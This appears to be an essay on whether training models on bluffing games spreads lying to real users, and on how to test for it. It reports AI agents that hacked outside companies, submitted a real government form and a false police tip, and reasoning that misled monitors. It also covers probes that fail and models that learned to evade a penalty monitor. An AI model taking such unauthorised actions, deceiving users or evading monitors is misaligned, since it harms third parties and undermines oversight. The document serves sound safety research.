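In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which the prompts themselves were wrong. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given the Claude models access to the real internet. The models then broke into outside organisations' systems.

Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the preceding task, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that the system was real. An unreleased research model made the same mistake, then realised the system was real and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the transcript, it usually carried on.

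Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It proceeded much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Permission also matters more in games than whether the situation is real. A human opponent in a Werewolf app is a real person, but the model may bluff because that person has agreed to the rules. A model that responds to evidence about permission is more likely to judge such cases correctly than one that only checks whether its surroundings are simulated.

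Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying that Claude believed it was in a simulation. The forum post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that such beliefs need more careful treatment when a model's reasoning is motivated. In its September assessment, Anthropic accepted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said. It also found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that looks for lies to customers could fail the same way if the model writes "the customer is playing along" before each lie.

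In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions, this time on real websites. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test in which an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the government website and submitted the real form. It did so several times in the same evaluation.

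Another case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), it filled in a form on a police site about an unsolved murder, indicating that it might have information. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them almost three months later. The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting destructive content, Mint reports, but didn't mention forms.

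Confusion between practice and reality may not fully explain the cases. Anthropic classifies most of them as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The model with the practice form may have known that the second form was real. Either way, the false tip shows that instructions are weak when they list only what is forbidden, which is a reason to name the permitted opponents in a game label.

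### Rare games among ordinary conversations

For a general assistant, even a small rate of mistakes causes trouble, because hardly any of its conversations are games. Suppose it has 10 million conversations and 1 in 1,000 is a game. It recognises 95% of the games and mistakes 5% of the other conversations for games. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

Games it recognises: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

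Real conversations it mistakes for games: 9,990,000 × 0.05 = 499,500

Share of apparent games that are real: 499,500 ÷ (9,500 + 499,500) = 98%

If the model lied in only 2% of the conversations it had misjudged, it would still lie to about 10,000 people.

A 5% false-alarm rate is realistic when a model tries to recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify whole transcripts. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the tests in each group, but also labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. Many of these false alarms seemed to come from people casually trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Such mistakes therefore affect some users more than others, and a bluffing model could harm a student revising for an exam.

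Models left to themselves raise the possibility of being in a simulation less often. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models, which is another reason to avoid a broad "simulation" label. But even with a false-alarm rate of 0.76% instead of 5%, about 89% of the apparent games would be real conversations. Reducing that share to half would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a rate that low, because it measures how well a model ranks conversations overall, not how many mistakes it makes at a particular cut-off.

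Missing a game also does much less harm than mistaking a real conversation for one, because the model only plays too honestly and the user can remind it of the rules. The developer can therefore set a strict standard for treating a conversation as a game. If the model recognised only 60% of games but mistook 1 real conversation in 10,000 for one, it would treat 6,000 games and 999 real conversations as games. Real conversations would then fall to 14% of those it treated as games. In an app where nearly every conversation is a game, a much looser standard would be enough.

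### Are games easier to recognise than tests?

These calculations may be too pessimistic because they use error rates for recognizing tests. People who design tests often try to make them look real, whereas people who want to play a game announce it. For example, a user names Werewolf, assigns the roles and waits for the model to accept one. A customer asking about a battery does none of this, and neither do most of the students whom GPT-5.2 mistook for testers. If a model bluffed only after a user explicitly started a game, it could plausibly mistake far fewer than 0.1% of real conversations for parlour games, though nobody seems to have measured this.

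Some evidence supports this reply. Souly and colleagues found that a distinctive task remained recognisable in realistic surroundings. Gemini dropped its MASK roles when told to stop, and Opus 4.7 was sensitive to clues about authorisation.

But even when a game has an explicit start, the model may not know who is outside it or when it has ended. The exercise Mythos 5 was attempting had a clear beginning, a named target and a list of machines to leave alone, but the developer was neither the target nor on the list. The practice form also had an obvious beginning, and the trouble came when the practice version disappeared. People, too, can gradually stop playing a game without saying so.

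Explicit rules can also be false. A dishonest shop could write in its system prompt that every customer has accepted the rules of a bargaining game. The customer would never see this, and the model couldn't check it. A safer rule would require some sign of agreement from the person the model is about to mislead. Developers could train for this by including customers who plainly haven't agreed to anything in the labelled episodes described earlier, where one of the conditions for bluffing fails.

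The reply is weakest for negotiation. A tenant might ask the model to play the landlord for practice, then paste in the landlord's latest email and ask what to write back. The subject, the figures and much of the wording stay the same, but the next message will go to a real person. When it isn't clear whether the practice has ended, the model can ask, and the user can answer in a few seconds. Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that a model pursuing a goal won't reliably stop to ask, so the developer would probably have to reward asking during training.

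## Testing the trained model and choosing a fallback

Developers can't tell from the evidence so far whether a particular label works on a particular model. To find out, they have to train the model with and without the label and count the lies in each case. He et al. came closest to this test, but they never varied the label.

### Training the models

The missing experiment needs five versions of one model, each with 10,000 training episodes.

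| Version | 7,500 episodes | Text added to the game prompts | Other 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | Mathematics | None | Mathematics |
| Unlabelled games | Games | None | Mathematics |
| Meaningless sentence | Games | The fact about Venus | Mathematics |
| Permissive label | Games | General permission to lie | Mathematics |
| Limited label | Games, some with questions from a user | Permission to lie only to the other players | Contrast examples that reward honesty |

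The games should include price negotiation as well as Werewolf, because a model can recognise Werewolf as a game without a label. Replacing the label with a meaningless sentence controls for conditionalization, in which the model ties the learned behaviour to the presence of the added text, whatever that text says.

The limited version differs from the permissive one in both its label and its other episodes, so if it does best, the contrast examples may be the only reason. A sixth version, with the meaningless sentence but otherwise the same episodes as the limited version, would show whether the wording matters. A developer who only wants to know whether the label and contrast examples work together could train just the first, second and fifth versions.

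The training set-up can follow the most stable method that He and colleagues found, which trained the model in one seat, with frozen copies as teammates and a different model as the opposing side. When one model played both sides, training collapsed near step 90. Results also varied widely between runs. After 180 steps, their main run won 54.4% of games of types absent from training, and a repeat of the same recipe won 38.1%. If only one of those runs had used the label, the 16-point difference would have looked like an effect of the label. Each version therefore needs several runs, perhaps five, and the developer should set the number of steps before looking at any honesty results.

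### Where to test them

The developer should test every model in five situations:

- Games with the text from its own training
- The same games without that text
- Ordinary assistance, such as the question about the laptop battery
- Assistance that resembles a game, such as selling a faulty car or negotiating a salary
- Ordinary and game-like requests that add "This isn't a game, and I'm relying on your answer"

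The last two are there to catch conditional misalignment. The measure of internal similarity that Kwon and colleagues tested can help the developer choose the most worrying requests from a long list, although they found only a correlation. It is also worth placing each model's own training text before a customer's question to see whether the text works as a trigger.

The invented figures below are rates of lying to users in game-like assistance.

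| Pattern | No games | Unlabelled games | Meaningless sentence | Permissive label | Limited label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover to contain | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Mere conditionalization | 2% | 12% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Containment | 2% | 12% | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| Failure | 2% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 11% |

In the second row, permission to lie does no better than a fact about Venus, so the model has probably learned to treat the text as a cue. Placing either text before a customer's question should bring many of the lies back. In the third row, the label's meaning makes a difference, and the limited version lies no more than the model that never played. This counts as containment only if it holds in ordinary assistance and when users deny that a game is under way, and if the model still bluffs in labelled games.

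Bluffing in unlabelled Werewolf isn't a failure, since the players have still agreed to the game. A model that bluffs there and stays honest with users has probably learned something about games. If it stops bluffing when the label is removed, it may be relying on the label's exact words.

The first row means little if the models never learned to play, a common problem in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. The developer should also check the win rate separately for each role and against an unfamiliar opponent. The model trained by He and colleagues won 74.4% of games on the hidden side against the opponent it trained with, up from 51.9% before reinforcement learning. Against a new opponent, it won 37.5% before and after. It had apparently learned to fool one model, so its honesty outside games is weak evidence of how honest a model with broader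 skill at deception would be there.

### What to count

The clearest measure is how often the model makes false statements to users about facts the developer put in the prompt. If the developer writes in the prompt that a laptop's battery is a replacement, a program or a second model can check the model's answer against that fact without guessing at the model's intentions. Smith and colleagues suggest that known falsehoods are a more workable target than deceptive intent, though they warn that it isn't clear how to count fiction.

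Concealed facts need to be counted separately from lies, because He and colleagues' model replaced many of its outright lies with evasions. Silence can also distort the results, since a model that doesn't reply can't state a falsehood. After reinforcement learning, their model took no action on about 4% of its turns in the honesty test, up from 0.1%.

To test for broken commitments, the developer can compare the model's plans, announcements and actions, as Shi and colleagues did. A model could improve its score on this measure just by promising less. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) avoids that problem by assigning the announcements, so every model has the same promises. But a model may be less likely to keep a promise it didn't write, so it makes sense to run both tests.

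### Existing tests and detectors

*Four Bridges* is a game built to measure how often a model deceives without being told to. Four players choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth 2 points to a player alone there and less if shared, and the fourth is a "death room" that costs a point. One player secretly knows which room is deadly. Three judge models label each message without knowing who holds the secret, and a program compares those labels with the game log. The result depends on what the player knew and did, so game vocabulary alone can't produce a high deception score.

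The definition of deception is broad and includes staying silent while another player heads for the death room. This game would be a good unfamiliar one for the experiment because the other players don't know that anyone has inside information, so they haven't agreed to be misled about it. When the researchers told everyone that one player had inside information, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of runs classified as outright false statements rose from 1 to 42, mostly because players denied having the information. A developer who looked only at total deception would miss that increase.

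The dataset in *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) has five settings: a card game called Bluff, a maze, an investment recommendation, a used-car sale and a job-offer negotiation. In Bluff, a player lays cards face down and announces their rank, and the announcement is deceptive if it doesn't match the cards. The car seller has a list of defects and deceives by hiding or playing down one of them. The job candidate deceives by inventing a better offer. A developer can use these settings to compare a legitimate bluff in the card game with lies that could harm a customer or an employer.

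The labels come from the hidden facts, so a model can't easily change them through its choice of words. Mistakes can still be mislabeled, since any wrong turn in the maze counts as deceptive. The published collection contains equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts by design, so it can't show how often a model lies. To measure that, the developer would have to run the five settings again on each trained model.

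Merrill and Srivastava also tried to predict the sentence in a model's reasoning at which it commits to deceiving. They trained detectors on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Detectors that used only words had an AUROC of at most 0.544, barely above chance, and detectors that used the model's internal activity reached 0.755. Words that indicate a bluff at cards are therefore almost no help in detecting deception in a car sale, and the internal signal carries over only moderately well.

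In another experiment, they identified a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, that supported deception in Bluff. Replacing the activity of those heads with activity from honest continuations made deceptive sentences 31 to 77% less likely in the other four settings. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads usually had an effect below 15%. These models therefore seem to use some of the same components to bluff at cards and to lie about a car, which makes it more plausible that training one would strengthen the other.

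Among Us is a game in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being caught. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained simple detectors, called probes, on a model's internal activity using examples from outside the game. The probes scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. However, almost all the deception came from impostors, and the prompt identifies the impostors, so Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probes might be responding to words associated with the role. The probes still did well on the deceptive statement without the written reasoning, which is some evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

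A fairer test compares true and false statements under the same role. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by placing a correct and an incorrect answer after the same prompt to play a character, such as a flat-earther. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed. Some were partly tracking whether an answer followed instructions instead of whether it was true.

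That flaw could ruin this experiment. A label that permits lying makes a lie fit the prompt better, so such a probe might rate the lie as more honest. The label would then seem to work even if the model lied just as often. Before trusting a probe, the developer should check that it can separate "I am the Seer" from "I am a werewolf" when the same werewolf player says each under the same label.

Even a good probe misses many false statements when the false-alarm rate must be low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements scored 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the transcripts containing them at a 2% false-alarm rate, and 18.9% at a 1% rate. Probes can help find transcripts to read, but the main results should come from facts the developer can check.

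### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a model lies in a fraction p of conversations. The chance of seeing no lies in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the developer needs a sample large enough to make that chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If the model tells no lies in 300 conversations, the developer can put an upper bound of about 1% on its rate of lying. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations with no lies, or about 4,700 with one.

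The same arithmetic applies to perfect scores. Three models in *Four Bridges* deceived in all 49 of their runs, but the paper's confidence interval extends down to 93%.

The word "independent" matters here. Ten answers to the same question about a battery are likely to be similar. With m answers per question and a correlation of r between them, the effective sample is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

so 3,000 conversations made of 300 questions asked ten times, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth only about 810. The bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.37%. It also applies only to the trained model in the test and to the kind of question in the sample. Another run with the same label could behave differently.

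Comparing two versions can also take a large sample. The developer needs about 2,300 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lying from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. The study by He and colleagues used 290 dialogues. It estimated that reinforcement learning reduced outright falsehoods by 15.9 points, with a 95% interval from 9.3 to 22.5, so a test of that size could easily miss a spillover effect of two or three points.

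Testing still takes little compute compared with training. Three assistance situations with 3,000 conversations each come to 9,000 conversations per model, whereas He and colleagues' main run consisted of 180 × 36 × 8 = 51,840 games.

### If the label isn't good enough

**Dropping the task** completely removes the rewarded bluffs, but also any useful skills the game was teaching. It also avoids the need to find deception in individual transcripts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that labelling harmful training data is expensive at scale and that even small amounts of mislabelled material could matter. They were writing about dangerous knowledge, but subtle insinuations in Werewolf would be just as hard to label.

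A prompt can restore some of the lost skill. He et al. gave an untrained model a strategy guide written by GPT-5, which raised its win rate on the three training games from 33.3% to 41.7%. The guide is a weak substitute for training, which raised the win rate to 81.1%.

A better compromise may be to drop only the werewolf seats from training. The village side's gains carried over to a new opponent, but the hidden side's did not. With the village side's training, wins across six games rose from 40.8% to 57.2%. A developer who wants transferable social skill might lose little by training only villagers and having another model play the werewolves. Nobody has tested whether this also prevents spillover.

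**Rewarding play without false statements** keeps the game but changes which strategies win. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to read whole transcripts and flag specific deceptions by the model. A separate verifier checks each flag, and confirmed deceptions reduce the model's reward. On a role-playing task, this method did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was a bluffing game.

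The model may learn whatever the checker misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy task in which answers about colour earned a bonus for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed", so a model penalized for detected words learned to write that a banana is "indeed" yellow. In a more realistic arithmetic task, a penalty eliminated the kind of cheating the monitor could detect, but the model cheated in another way about 26% of the time, which a test using the same monitor would have missed.

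In Werewolf, penalising only false statements would probably encourage more accusations against innocent players. The game records what each player knows, so the developer can penalise those accusations too. That still leaves selective silence, and the model will no longer learn to bluff.

**A separate game model** can bluff without affecting the assistant, because training it never changes the assistant's weights. The developer has to maintain two models, and the assistant gets none of the reasoning benefits that may have motivated the training. The game model also needs its own honesty tests, since a player might ask it a real question, such as one about a subscription. A removable module could avoid some of the duplication. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put dangerous knowledge into modules that a developer can switch on or off.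 A habit of lying may be harder to isolate than knowledge, however.

**Gradient routing** lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour but puts much of that learning in parameters that the developer later deletes. Ward and colleagues added two sets of parameters to a model, one to keep and one to discard. When the monitor flagged a transcript, training updated only the set to discard, while other transcripts updated both. The monitor never changed the reward, so training did not reward the model for evading it. They also trained the model with only the kept set active, usually on separate tasks, so that it would still work after the deletion.

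In the arithmetic task, an 8-billion-parameter model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. Its solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Deleting one set without routing left the cheating rate at about 22%. In a supervised experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model didn't cheat on any of 99 tasks even when told to, although the monitor had flagged only a fifth of the cheating in its training data. By the rule above, 99 tasks without cheating are only enough to put the rate below about 3%.

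Discarding the parameters can remove useful skills. In a separate comparison by Africa and Holmes, the model Gemma wrote correct code for 32% of problems after gradient routing and 67% after stratified inoculation. Some other routing runs failed. However, gradient routing did well on the harassment task where their hidden token had failed, with Qwen scoring 4 instead of 50.

Werewolf would be a hard case for the method, because playing the werewolf well almost always involves deception. If the monitor flagged every such game, everything the model learned as a werewolf would go into the parameters to discard. Villager games could still update both those parameters and the ones to keep, so discarding the first set might remove the model's skill at misleading other players but leave its skill at reading them.

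These matches between results and fallbacks are judgments, since nobody has compared the fallbacks on bluffing games.

| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| Game skill didn't improve | Fix the training and repeat the test before drawing any conclusion about honesty |
| Unlabelled games cause no extra lies to users, in a sample large enough to detect them | Keep the games, with or without a label |
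| The limited label matches the model without games in every kind of assistance | Keep the label and repeat the tests after later training |
| The meaningless sentence works as well as the permissive label | Treat the label as a trigger, add contrast examples and test again |
| Lies return in game-like requests, and the product needs a bluffing opponent | Use a separate game model |
| Lies return in game-like requests, and the games are only there to teach other skills | Try gradient routing, and check that those skills survive the deletion |
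| Most of the lies come from one task, such as price negotiation | Reward that task without false statements, and count concealment separately |
| Every version trained on games lies more, and the other fallbacks fail or cost too much | Drop the task, starting with the roles that reward deception |
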